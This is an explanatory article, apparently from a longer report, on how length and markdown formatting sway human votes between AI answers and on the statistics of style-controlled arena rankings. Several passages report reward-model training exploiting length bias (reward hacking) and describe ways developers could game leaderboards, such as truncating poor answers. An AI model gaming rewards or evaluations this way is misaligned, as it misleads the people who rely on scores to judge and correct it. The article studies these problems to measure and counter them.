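# Estimating how much length and formatting change human preferences between AI answers

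## How human preferences between AI answers are recorded and modelled

Developers of AI chat systems rely on large collections of human comparisons to rank models and train new ones. In each comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. In many collections, the longer or more heavily formatted answer tends to win. Researchers disagree about how much of this tendency comes from length and formatting themselves and how much comes from the content of longer answers.

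Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" One answer says in a single sentence to boil it for six and a half minutes, then put it straight into cold water. The other is about 200 words long, with a header, a bulleted list of times from runny to hard, a few words in bold and a note on altitude. The person votes for the second answer. They may have thought the layout looked competent, needed the note on altitude because they live in the mountains, or skimmed both answers and picked the longer one. The label records only that the second answer won, so it is equally consistent with all three explanations.

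### Where the labels come from

The egg vote has the form of a battle, the unit of data in a public arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these websites, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous AI models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". An undecided visitor can keep chatting before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast when the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. By January 2024, nine months after it opened, the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

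Other arenas collect preferences in different settings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that interrupts registered users' conversations to offer a second answer from another model. The French government runs Compar:IA, an arena mostly for prompts in French.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Depending on the student and the pair of models, they agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. *compar:IA* (2026), the data paper of the French arena, warns that some users may not read both answers and may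 go by length, tone or formatting instead, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Paid raters work under closer supervision. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 raters compared pairs of answers to over 40,000 prompts. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. In their guidelines, they also asked raters to score verbosity separately, from succinct to verbose, so that raters could record wordiness outside the overall verdict.

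Raters gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons in the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). These reasons show what raters believe they valued, but not necessarily what caused their votes. A rater who was drawn in by neat bullet points can sincerely write "more thorough", and the label would not reveal the mistake.

### Ranking and training

An arena's ranking matters commercially, and a developer who knows that voters like headers can add them to its model's answers. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the arena's leaderboard. The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth under style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta had entered a version customized to optimize for human preference. The same kind of adjustment can change rankings much more. *What Wins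 a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 it lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on the French leaderboard and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

The size of the adjustment for style therefore matters a great deal. An adjustment that overstates the effect of style lowers the scores of models whose long answers are better because they contain more, while one that understates it still lets models score higher by padding their answers.

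Developers also use these labels to train chat models. They fit a reward model, which scores an answer by how likely people are to prefer it, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model can learn any link between length and winning in the labels, and training then strongly exploits that link. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 result from Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. The paper treats this as the prime example of a quality gain that turns out to be a length gain. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of a model's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The survey *Reward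 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common way that training raises scores without improving answers.

Correcting too much for length can also lead reward models to make mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each had to choose between a wrong answer and a right one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480 words). An older reward model did better when the right answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, did worse, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

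A length penalty can also change other qualities of the answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted points for each token during training, which made answers shorter, as intended. The answers also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

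### Counting style

To estimate the effect of style, researchers must first choose style attributes, which are measurable properties of how an answer is presented. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, chose four: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Headers, lists and bold elements are written in markdown, a plain-text notation that chat websites display as formatting.

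Studies mostly count formatting by matching text patterns. Zilinskas and colleagues count a header wherever a line starts with one to six hash signs and a space. They count a line as a list item if it starts with a dash, an asterisk, a plus sign, or a number followed by a full stop, and they count text between double asterisks as one bold span. These rules are crude in places, since a whole sentence in bold counts the same as a single bold word. Definitions also differ between arenas. The French study counts list items, whereas Scale AI combines all markdown elements into one total.

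The recorded text must match what the voter saw. In 11% of the French battles, the conversation continued after the vote, so Zilinskas and colleagues cut each record off at the vote. They also removed hidden reasoning, which some models produce before the visible answer. The remaining text was fairly long, with a median of 691 tokens.

Token counts can differ from human judgments of wordiness. Wang and colleagues told their raters to judge verbosity against what the prompt called for, so two answers of equal length could get different scores. For example, two hundred words is long for an answer about boiling an egg but very short for one about the causes of the First World War. The arena token counts don't adjust for this, although both answers in a battle at least respond to the same prompt.

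### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because each battle involves only two AI models and some pairs meet far more often than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, written β, and ties the difference between two strengths to the chance of winning:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

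Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every strength does not change the predictions. An arena therefore fixes the scale by convention, for example by setting the average to 1000. Ties also need a convention. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each side, while Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties.

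Suppose A's strength exceeds B's by 0.25 on the logit scale. This gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so the odds are e to the power 0.25, or 1.28 to 1, and the probability that A wins is 1.28 divided by 2.28, about 56%. Arenas publish their ratings in the points used in chess, which are calculated by multiplying the strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, so the gap of 0.25 becomes 43 points.

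| Gap in strength (logits) | Odds of winning | Win probability | Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 to 1 | 56.2% | 43 |
| 0.50 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1.00 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 400 |

A gap that looks wide on a leaderboard can mean only a modest advantage in a single vote. In the sample output published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the arena's leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1061. That 63-point difference gives Pro about a 59% chance of beating Flash in a single vote.

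The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain of models. Early data from Chiang and colleagues allow a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, and that older GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 59%. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time, and it won 76%. The older GPT-4 also beat a version of Gemini Pro in 61% of their battles, so the same calculation predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Gemini Pro 77% of the time, but it won 71%. One number per model is a good summary, but it does not predict every match-up accurately.

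Researchers often report the influence of style as a percentage change in the odds of an answer being preferred. A 20% rise in the odds increases an evenly matched answer's win rate from 50% to 54.5%, but increases a 90% win rate only to 91.5%. Experimental results given in percentage points and regression results given in odds can therefore look more different than they are.

Reward models commonly use the same equation, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each AI model. Again, only differences between scores matter, and only for answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so it can be impossible to distinguish a feature that merely accompanies quality from one that is part of it.

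### Association and causal effect

In Scale AI's arena, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The technical report presents this as an effect of length, but the figures alone show only an association between length and winning. The causal effect is how much an answer's chance of winning would change if someone changed its length. The association can differ widely from the causal effect, because the AI models that write long answers may also be the ones that get more things right.

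Although few people enjoy waiting, Scale AI found that slower answers did better with voters, even in a regression that also controlled for length and formatting. It suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern instead. Adding an artificial pause would be expected to make an answer more popular only if the first explanation is correct.

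Statisticians define causal effects precisely using potential outcomes. In the egg example, the long answer could be shown in two versions, one as the voter saw it and one with the same words in plain paragraphs, without the header, bullets or bold. The two potential outcomes are the vote this person would cast on seeing the first version and the vote they would cast on seeing the second. The effect of the formatting on this person is the difference between those votes. If the long answer would have won either way, the formatting had no effect. Comparing the original with a version that also lacked the note on altitude would define a different effect. The person voted only once, on one version, so the other outcome never happened and can't be recovered from the record.

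The average effect is easier to estimate, provided that people are randomly assigned to the versions they see. Suppose 1,000 people ask the egg question, and a coin toss for each person decides whether they see the formatted or the plain version of the long answer next to the one-sentence answer. The two groups will then have roughly equal numbers of people who live in the mountains and people who skim, and will also be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. If the long answer wins 60% of votes in the formatted group and 55% in the plain group, the best estimate of the average effect of formatting is five percentage points.

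Because the groups are only roughly equal, chance could explain some of the difference in their results. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the true effect could still be zero. With 5,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about two points.

Arenas randomize which AI models are compared. In the French data, 72% of the decisive votes came from randomly chosen pairs. This randomization supports causal claims about swapping one AI model for another, but not about style, because each model's habits of length and layout are not randomized separately from its knowledge and mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore call their analysis of style "still observational" and say that they hope to run randomized trials. Zilinskas and colleagues, using a different arena and two more years of AI models, also conclude that telling a bias towards presentation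 from a preference for better answers requires an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed.

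## What the effect of length or formatting can mean, and what each design identifies

The question "How much does length affect votes?" can be about padding, fuller answers, or AI models that usually write long answers. Each reading has its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, so two careful studies can report very different numbers without either having made a mistake.

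### Three estimands in one example

An editor could stretch the one-sentence answer about soft-boiled eggs (six and a half minutes, then cold water) to sixty words without adding a fact, by praising the question, remarking that many people wonder about it, and repeating the cooking time at the end. The *effect at fixed content* is the resulting change in the probability that people prefer the answer. To find this effect for formatting, the editor would keep every word and only add or remove markdown.

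Someone could instead ask the AI model that wrote the sentence for a longer answer. The model would probably add times for firmer eggs and a note on altitude, which some voters would find useful. The resulting change in the probability that voters prefer the answer would be the *total effect of lengthening*, which includes the effect of any added information. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured an effect of this kind in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using a language model as the judge instead of people. A version of GPT-4 won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise. The detailed answers presumably had more content as well as more words, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two the judge favored.

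The remaining estimand compares AI models. Suppose model A wrote the 200-word answer with the header and bullets, and model B wrote the single sentence. The *difference between the models at equal style* is how much more often A would win than B if their answers had the same length and markup. Style-controlled rankings are meant to estimate this difference. Li and colleagues introduced style control to the arena in LMSYS's post *Does style matter?*, where they motivated it with two imaginary models. One is accurate and good at code but terse, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long answers in attractive markdown. They wanted each model's score to reflect its substance.

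"Equal style" doesn't specify how the answers came to be equal. An editor could cut the padding from A's answers but keep the note on altitude. A user could tell both models to write exactly 60 words, and A might then drop the note. An analyst could select the battles in which the two answers happened to be about equally long. These procedures can give different results, and a ranking "controlled for length" could be based on any of them.

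The effect at fixed content also depends on the answers a study starts from. Removing the bullets from a list of cooking times could make it much harder to read, whereas putting a bullet in front of a single sentence would hardly help. In *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the average effect among answers that have an attribute from the average effect among answers that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. A study that only strips formatting from formatted answers measures the effect among formatted answers, and its result may not apply to plain ones.

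### What an arena randomizes

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry regression. For a single style attribute *s*, such as length, the equation becomes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The strengths β now describe how the models would compare if the difference in style were zero, and γ is the style coefficient. The same regression on the same votes estimates both, but randomization supports one estimate much more than the other.

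Because the platform draws the models at random, a raw difference in win rates is the causal effect of swapping one whole model for another, including any tendency to write long answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the platform changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models. This slightly complicates the comparison, because models from different months may have been judged by different voters.

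The style coefficient has no such support. Each model's strength already includes the effect of its average length, so the regression estimates γ mostly from battles between the same two models in which the gap in length was unusually large or small. A might write 300 words in one battle and 150 in another. If the difference came only from random word choice, and the extra words carried nothing useful, the comparison is as good as an experiment. But A may have written more because it worked through more of the problem, which could also have made the answer better. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that in their French data, accounting for which model wrote each answer removes stable differences between models but does not isolate the causal effect of style within a model.

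### Confounder or mediator

LMSYS describes length as a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it an "undesirable mediator". A confounder affects both the cause being studied and the outcome, while a mediator is a variable through which the cause acts. In a comparison of AI models, length could be a confounder only if it influenced which models the platform drew, but the platform draws them before they answer. The model influences the length of the answer, which may then influence the vote, so "mediator" is the right term for this comparison. Dubois and colleagues also use "confounder" in places, and LMSYS admits that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

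Because length is a mediator, the raw ranking already shows which model voters prefer, and the adjusted ranking measures something different. If length were a confounder, the raw ranking would be biased and the adjustment would correct it. Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that they want to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' outputs had the same length. They fit a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. Their approach follows methods for estimating a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a cause when a mediator is held at a chosen value.

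Calling the mediator "undesirable" adds the value judgment that votes won through length should not count. Few people would object to discarding votes that A won by repeating the cooking time, but it is harder to justify discarding votes from people in the mountains who needed the note on altitude.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate these two routes. They model an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* does not depend on length and covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Repeating an answer three times added length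 but no information, and these answers won less than half of the time. Verbose answers full of broad, unrelated details also won less than half of the time. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length raises win rates mainly by adding information.

This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. An answer that appears three times in a row looks broken, and unrelated details make an answer less relevant. Neither resembles the polite padding that a voter might mistake for care. The judge was also a language model, so the results do not show how people react to padding.

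Statistical adjustment for a mediator can also remove too much of an effect, including in studies outside arenas. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined a model whose style training had reduced the share of its answers containing certain disclosures by about 22 percentage points. The researchers found that conditioning on length over-adjusted, because the training had itself changed length. They then told the models to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and these assigned lengths reproduced most of the gap. They concluded only that a change in length is enough to produce such a gap, not that the training had worked through length.

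When the goal is to estimate the effect of length itself, the AI model becomes a confounder, because it influences both the length of an answer and its chance of winning. The regression adjusts for this by including the models' strengths. It does not adjust for how thoroughly the model worked out a particular answer, which is also a confounder. In LMSYS's example, a step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the adjustment to the emotional tone of answers and gives the same warning, since positive-sounding answers may also be better ones.

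### The Table 2 fallacy

LMSYS takes a big style coefficient γ to mean that the attribute "has a big effect on the response", and so ranks length as the dominant style factor. This treats γ as an estimate of the attribute's effect when content is held fixed, although the regression includes γ to adjust the models' strengths.

Epidemiologists call this kind of reading the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers often list the adjusted estimates for every variable in a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, use the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may influence both, so the regression controls for them. If no other controls are needed, the coefficient for HIV measures its total effect on stroke, while the coefficient for smoking measures only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass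 through HIV. If an unmeasured factor makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke, the HIV coefficient still measures HIV's total effect, but the smoking coefficient no longer measures an effect of smoking. More generally, *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* notes that a regression applies one set of controls to all its variables, even when different variables need different ones.

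In the arena, length corresponds to smoking, thoroughness to the unmeasured factor, and the AI model to age. In the medical example, the coefficient for age becomes biased too. Age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking, so holding smoking fixed creates an artificial association between them. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider. Similarly, the model and the thoroughness of the particular answer both influence length, so holding length fixed biases the rankings.

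Suppose A usually writes 200 words and B usually writes 60. When their answers are equally long, A has probably been less thorough than usual, or B more thorough. Battles at equal length therefore tend to compare A's weaker answers with B's better ones, so the adjusted ranking understates A's strength. Omitting thoroughness thus distorts both the style coefficient and the style-controlled strengths.

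### How large the distortion can be

The standard formula for omitted-variable bias shows the size of the problem. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that voters lean towards one answer or the other according to a latent score *V*, which nobody observes directly:

$$V = \beta_A - \beta_B + 0.05\,L + 0.40\,C + \text{noise}$$

*L* is the difference in length between the two answers and *C* is the difference in completeness, each in standard units. The true effect of length at fixed content is 0.05. The arena records length but not completeness, and among battles between the same two models, each extra unit of length goes with 0.5 extra units of completeness. A regression on length alone then estimates

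$$\hat\gamma = 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The estimate of 0.25 is five times the true effect at fixed content, 0.05. In a battle between evenly matched answers, an effect of 0.05 raises the longer answer's chance of winning to 51.2%, and an effect of 0.25 raises it to 56.2%. The formula is exact for a linear regression on the latent score. A logistic regression on votes would give a slightly smaller estimate, because omitting any influence on the votes shrinks logistic coefficients a little. The estimate would be about 0.24 if the variation in completeness that length does not explain has a standard deviation of one unit.

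Whether 0.25 is wrong depends on which effect we want to estimate. If asking a model for one more unit of length makes it add half a unit of completeness, then 0.25 is the total effect of lengthening. But the slope of 0.5 might exist only because careful work makes answers both longer and more complete. Asking for more length could then add only padding, and the effect would be 0.05. The arena's votes would look the same in both cases.

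The error also affects rankings. Suppose model A's answers are on average one unit longer and one unit more complete than model B's, and the models are otherwise equal.

| A's lead over B (invented numbers) | Logits | Arena points | A's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answers as written | 0.45 | 78 | 61.1% |
| After removing only the effect of length at fixed content | 0.40 | 69 | 59.9% |
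| Under style control | 0.20 | 35 | 55.0% |

Style control subtracts 0.25 for A's extra length, which cuts A's lead by more than half, to 0.20, although length at fixed content accounts for only 0.05 of the original lead. A's lead would also fall to 0.20 if someone told A to write one unit less and it lost half a unit of completeness as a result. A developer choosing a model for short replies might want to know this, but the adjusted ranking would mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of substance with the padding removed.

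A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness by cutting off a model's answers to the questions it handles badly, as Dubois and colleagues point out. The model's poor answers would all be short, so the regression would attribute the losses to shortness and compensate the model for them. To prevent this, they slightly penalize large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

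### What the regression has to assume

γ equals the effect at fixed content only if nothing unmeasured affects both style and the vote, once the regression has accounted for the models and any other controls. No amount of voting data can establish this. Ten times as many battles would shrink the margin of error around 0.25 without moving the estimate towards 0.05.

The data also need overlap, meaning enough battles in which style and quality favor different answers, such as a short, complete answer against a long, thin one. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares methods of assessing quality, had almost no overlap for length in its original human comparisons. Its researchers produced pairs of outputs in which one was better by design, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but almost every such choice was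 also a vote for the longer output. The researchers later reversed the lengths by regenerating outputs, though they caution that this may have changed the quality too.

The third assumption is that the regression has the right functional form. A single length coefficient implies that a given difference in length has the same effect on the log odds for a question about an egg as for one about the First World War. Researchers also have to choose how the effect grows with the difference. LMSYS divides the difference by the two answers' combined length, while Dubois and colleagues use a curve that flattens out when the difference is large. Researchers can check such choices against the votes when there is plenty of overlap, but otherwise the estimate depends heavily on the curve they chose.

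Errors in measuring style can also bias the estimated effect. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) studies the use of an automatic label in place of a property that readers perceive. It proves that mistakes in the label pull the estimated effect towards zero if the label is better than chance, the property's effect has the same direction in all texts, and the analysis adjusts for the confounding content. The proof concerns properties that are either present or absent, but it suggests that crude markdown counts could lead a regression to understate the effect of formatting, while missing information about content could lead the same regression to overstate it.

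### What a rewrite has to assume

A rewriting experiment randomly assigns voters to versions of an answer, but it still requires that the edit be well defined and that the rewrite change nothing else that matters to them.

An instruction such as "make this answer longer" allows many different edits. A writer could repeat the cooking time, add a story about breakfast, or explain why the yolk sets after the white. If an experiment allows all of these, it estimates an average effect over the edits the writer happened to make. Reber and colleagues make the same point about helpfulness. An experiment that asks for a "more helpful" rewrite studies a different attribute from one that asks for additional relevant information. They regard some ambiguity as unavoidable, and recommend reading the rewrites and refining the instruction until it has the intended effect.

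Off-target changes are more troublesome, because they can go unnoticed. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos in almost any text it rewrote, whatever else they had asked it to change. A voter who then preferred the new version might have been responding to the spelling. (Double rewriting, which compares the rewritten answer with a second rewrite that reverses the change, can cancel errors that occur in both directions.)

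Random assignment does not solve this problem. Fong and Grimmer prove this for text experiments in general in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. Researchers can randomize who reads which text, but to vary one property they must change the text, which may change other properties too. Fong and Grimmer show that a simple comparison of readers is valid if the other properties are unrelated to the one under study or have no effect on readers. The same conditions rule out omitted-variable bias in a regression. In one of their invented examples, negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points, but a perfectly randomized experiment gives an estimate of 10.7 points because the negative advertisements also differ in how often they discuss policy.

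Such flaws are common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments, including 29 survey experiments. In 66% of the survey experiments, another property of the text could have been responsible for the result. In 97%, each condition used only one text, so the findings might not hold for other texts even if the edit changed only the intended property. An experiment on AI answers can address both problems by rewriting many different answers and checking what else changed along with the length.

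Both designs thus depend on assumptions about the text, but those assumptions are easier to check for a rewrite, because anyone can compare the two versions. Arena data contain no comparable record of why an answer was unusually long. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, included such a check in an experiment on political arguments. Some participants wrote arguments, and others edited them with instructions to change only how much intellectual humility they expressed. The researchers could then compare each original with its edit and judge whether the editor had followed the instructions.

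### Whether content can stay fixed when length changes

An experimenter who holds content fixed needs a rule for deciding when two answers have the same content. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls such a rule a codebook function. It reduces a text, which is too complicated to analyse directly, to a category or a few numbers. Counting tokens is a codebook function for length. A codebook function for content could list an answer's factual claims, score its correctness, or judge whether following it would cook the egg. Egami and colleagues argue that no codebook is correct for every research question. "Length at fixed content" therefore has no definite meaning until the experimenter specifies what counts as content.

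The effect of length or formatting can be defined so strictly that it is impossible to estimate. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) divides a text into the property under study and everything else. The *natural effect* of a property includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The *isolated effect* is the effect of the property alone, averaged over the same variety of surrounding text whether the property is present or absent. Estimating the isolated effect requires overlap, which means that any given surrounding text could occur with or without the property. Lin and colleagues note that the effect therefore can't be estimated for a property that the rest of the text fully determines.

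Length can't vary while everything else stays fixed if "everything else" includes all the words, because two answers with identical words have the same length. The effect of length at fixed content makes sense only if content is defined more loosely, such as "the same factual claims", so that a 20-word answer and a 60-word answer can have the same content.

Researchers who try to capture content more precisely can run into the same wall. One might hope to rescue the arena regression by adding a detailed summary of each answer's content, perhaps the internal representation that a language model computes from it. Fong and Grimmer see an advantage in working with texts here, since every confounding property of a text is in the text and researchers can measure any that they think of. But a rich representation may also encode the property under study. Lin and colleagues describe a tradeoff between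 fidelity, which is how well the summary predicts people's responses, and overlap. They bound the bias from whatever the summary leaves out:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here σ is larger when the summary predicts responses poorly, and ν is larger when overlap is weak. The researcher chooses *C_Y* for how much the omitted features could add to predicting the responses, and *C_D* for how much they could add to the weights that balance the two groups of texts. A richer summary tends to reduce σ but increase ν, so adding detail does not necessarily reduce bias.

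Tierney and colleagues tested this using their political arguments, where they knew the true effects and had ensured enough overlap. One method based on a language model nevertheless gave 15% to 33% of the texts, depending on the outcome, an estimated probability of having the property that was close to 0 or 1. The language-model methods did worse than a method that used only which words occurred in each text. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose using language models to generate the texts for an experiment. Tierney and colleagues object that this approach relies on an untestable assumption about the model's internal representation.

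The treatment can also be defined as either what the writer intends or what the reader perceives, and Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the effects of the two. Telling an AI model to write at length intervenes on the writer, so the effect includes everything the model adds as a result, as in the total effect of lengthening. The effect at fixed content is closer to the effect of changing how long the answer seems to a reader who takes in the same information. Pryzant and colleagues show that the effects of intention and perception are equal if readers perceive exactly what the writer intended, there is overlap, and the text accounts for all confounding. These conditions are doubtful for length. An answer meant to be thorough may strike the reader as wordy, and 200 words under clear headers can look shorter than 200 words in one block.

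Some kinds of content also need space. An answer of fifteen words can hardly give times for five kinds of egg and explain the effect of altitude. Fong and Grimmer discuss features that can occur only when the property under study is present. They say the analyst can either measure such a feature and adjust for it or count it as part of the treatment. Counting the note on altitude as part of the treatment leads to the total effect of lengthening. Adjusting for it leads towards the effect at fixed content, but only among answers that could have been longer or shorter without losing the note. Padding, repetition and wordy phrasing can be added or removed without changing the content, but it may not be possible to shorten a full explanation of a difficult proof without losing some of it.

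Even padding makes an answer take longer to read and may make its main point harder to find, and no editor can remove these effects. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that result from the treatment, such as the hostile tone of a negative advertisement, because they are part of the treatment. By the same reasoning, the extra reading time is part of the effect of length. A complimentary opening is not, because an editor could pad the answer without one. If voters liked the compliment, the experiment would have measured its effect along with that of length.

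Markup comes much closer to the ideal. An experimenter can display exactly the same words with and without bold, or turn a sequence of short paragraphs into a bulleted list, so overlap exists by construction and anyone can check that the words match. But headers usually add a few words, and turning a flowing paragraph into bullets often removes words such as "because" and "then" that connected its parts. Layout can also carry information. The cook can see from numbered steps for the egg that the cold water comes last, even when the words alone leave the order unclear.

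## Regression adjustment in Chatbot Arena's rankings

The regression behind Arena's style-controlled rankings began as a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models that has no human voters. The model being tested and a baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

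AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length, because people in the data they analyzed had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the AI judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues thought this exploited the AI judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In 2024 they published a correction, length-controlled AlpacaEval.

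### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on a tested model *m* and the baseline *b*:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The logistic function σ turns log odds into a probability. The θs are the models' strengths, the ℓs are the lengths of their answers, and *d* is the difficulty of instruction *x*. The ψs describe how strongly each model's results depend on difficulty. The weight on length, φ, differs between tested models.

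The tanh function makes the effect of extra length level off. If the standard deviation of the length difference is 200 tokens, an answer 20 tokens longer than the baseline's gets a length score of 0.10, one 200 tokens longer gets 0.76, and one 400 tokens longer gets 0.96. Going from 400 to 1,000 extra tokens adds only 0.04.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

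"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested whether telling a model to write more still raised its score after adjusting for length. One version of GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give more detail. The adjustment narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1 gained 8.7 percentage points when told to give more detail before the adjustment, and 5.0 after it. This is good evidence that the adjustment makes the score harder to raise with a prompt, but the test can't show whether it discounts useful detail along with padding.

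A second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for 38 models in both. Adjusting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for style, so that ranking still reflected human voters' preference for length. The adjustment still brought the AI judge's ranking closer to theirs, most likely because the judge had given length more weight than people did.

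Dubois and colleagues also tested whether their method could be gamed. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Regression adjustment raised this to 25.9% without a penalty on large length coefficients and to 12.2% with one, still more than three times the raw rate.

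A simpler correction averages a model's win rate over two groups: instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's and instructions where it was shorter. This correlated less well with the arena than the regression did, and the truncation attack raised the corrected score by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference did nearly as well as the regression and resisted the attack better. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because it estimates a defined causal quantity and its result is still a win rate.

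The correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

### Applying the method to human votes

In August 2024, Li and colleagues applied regression adjustment to the rankings in Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS then ran. They had noticed that GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

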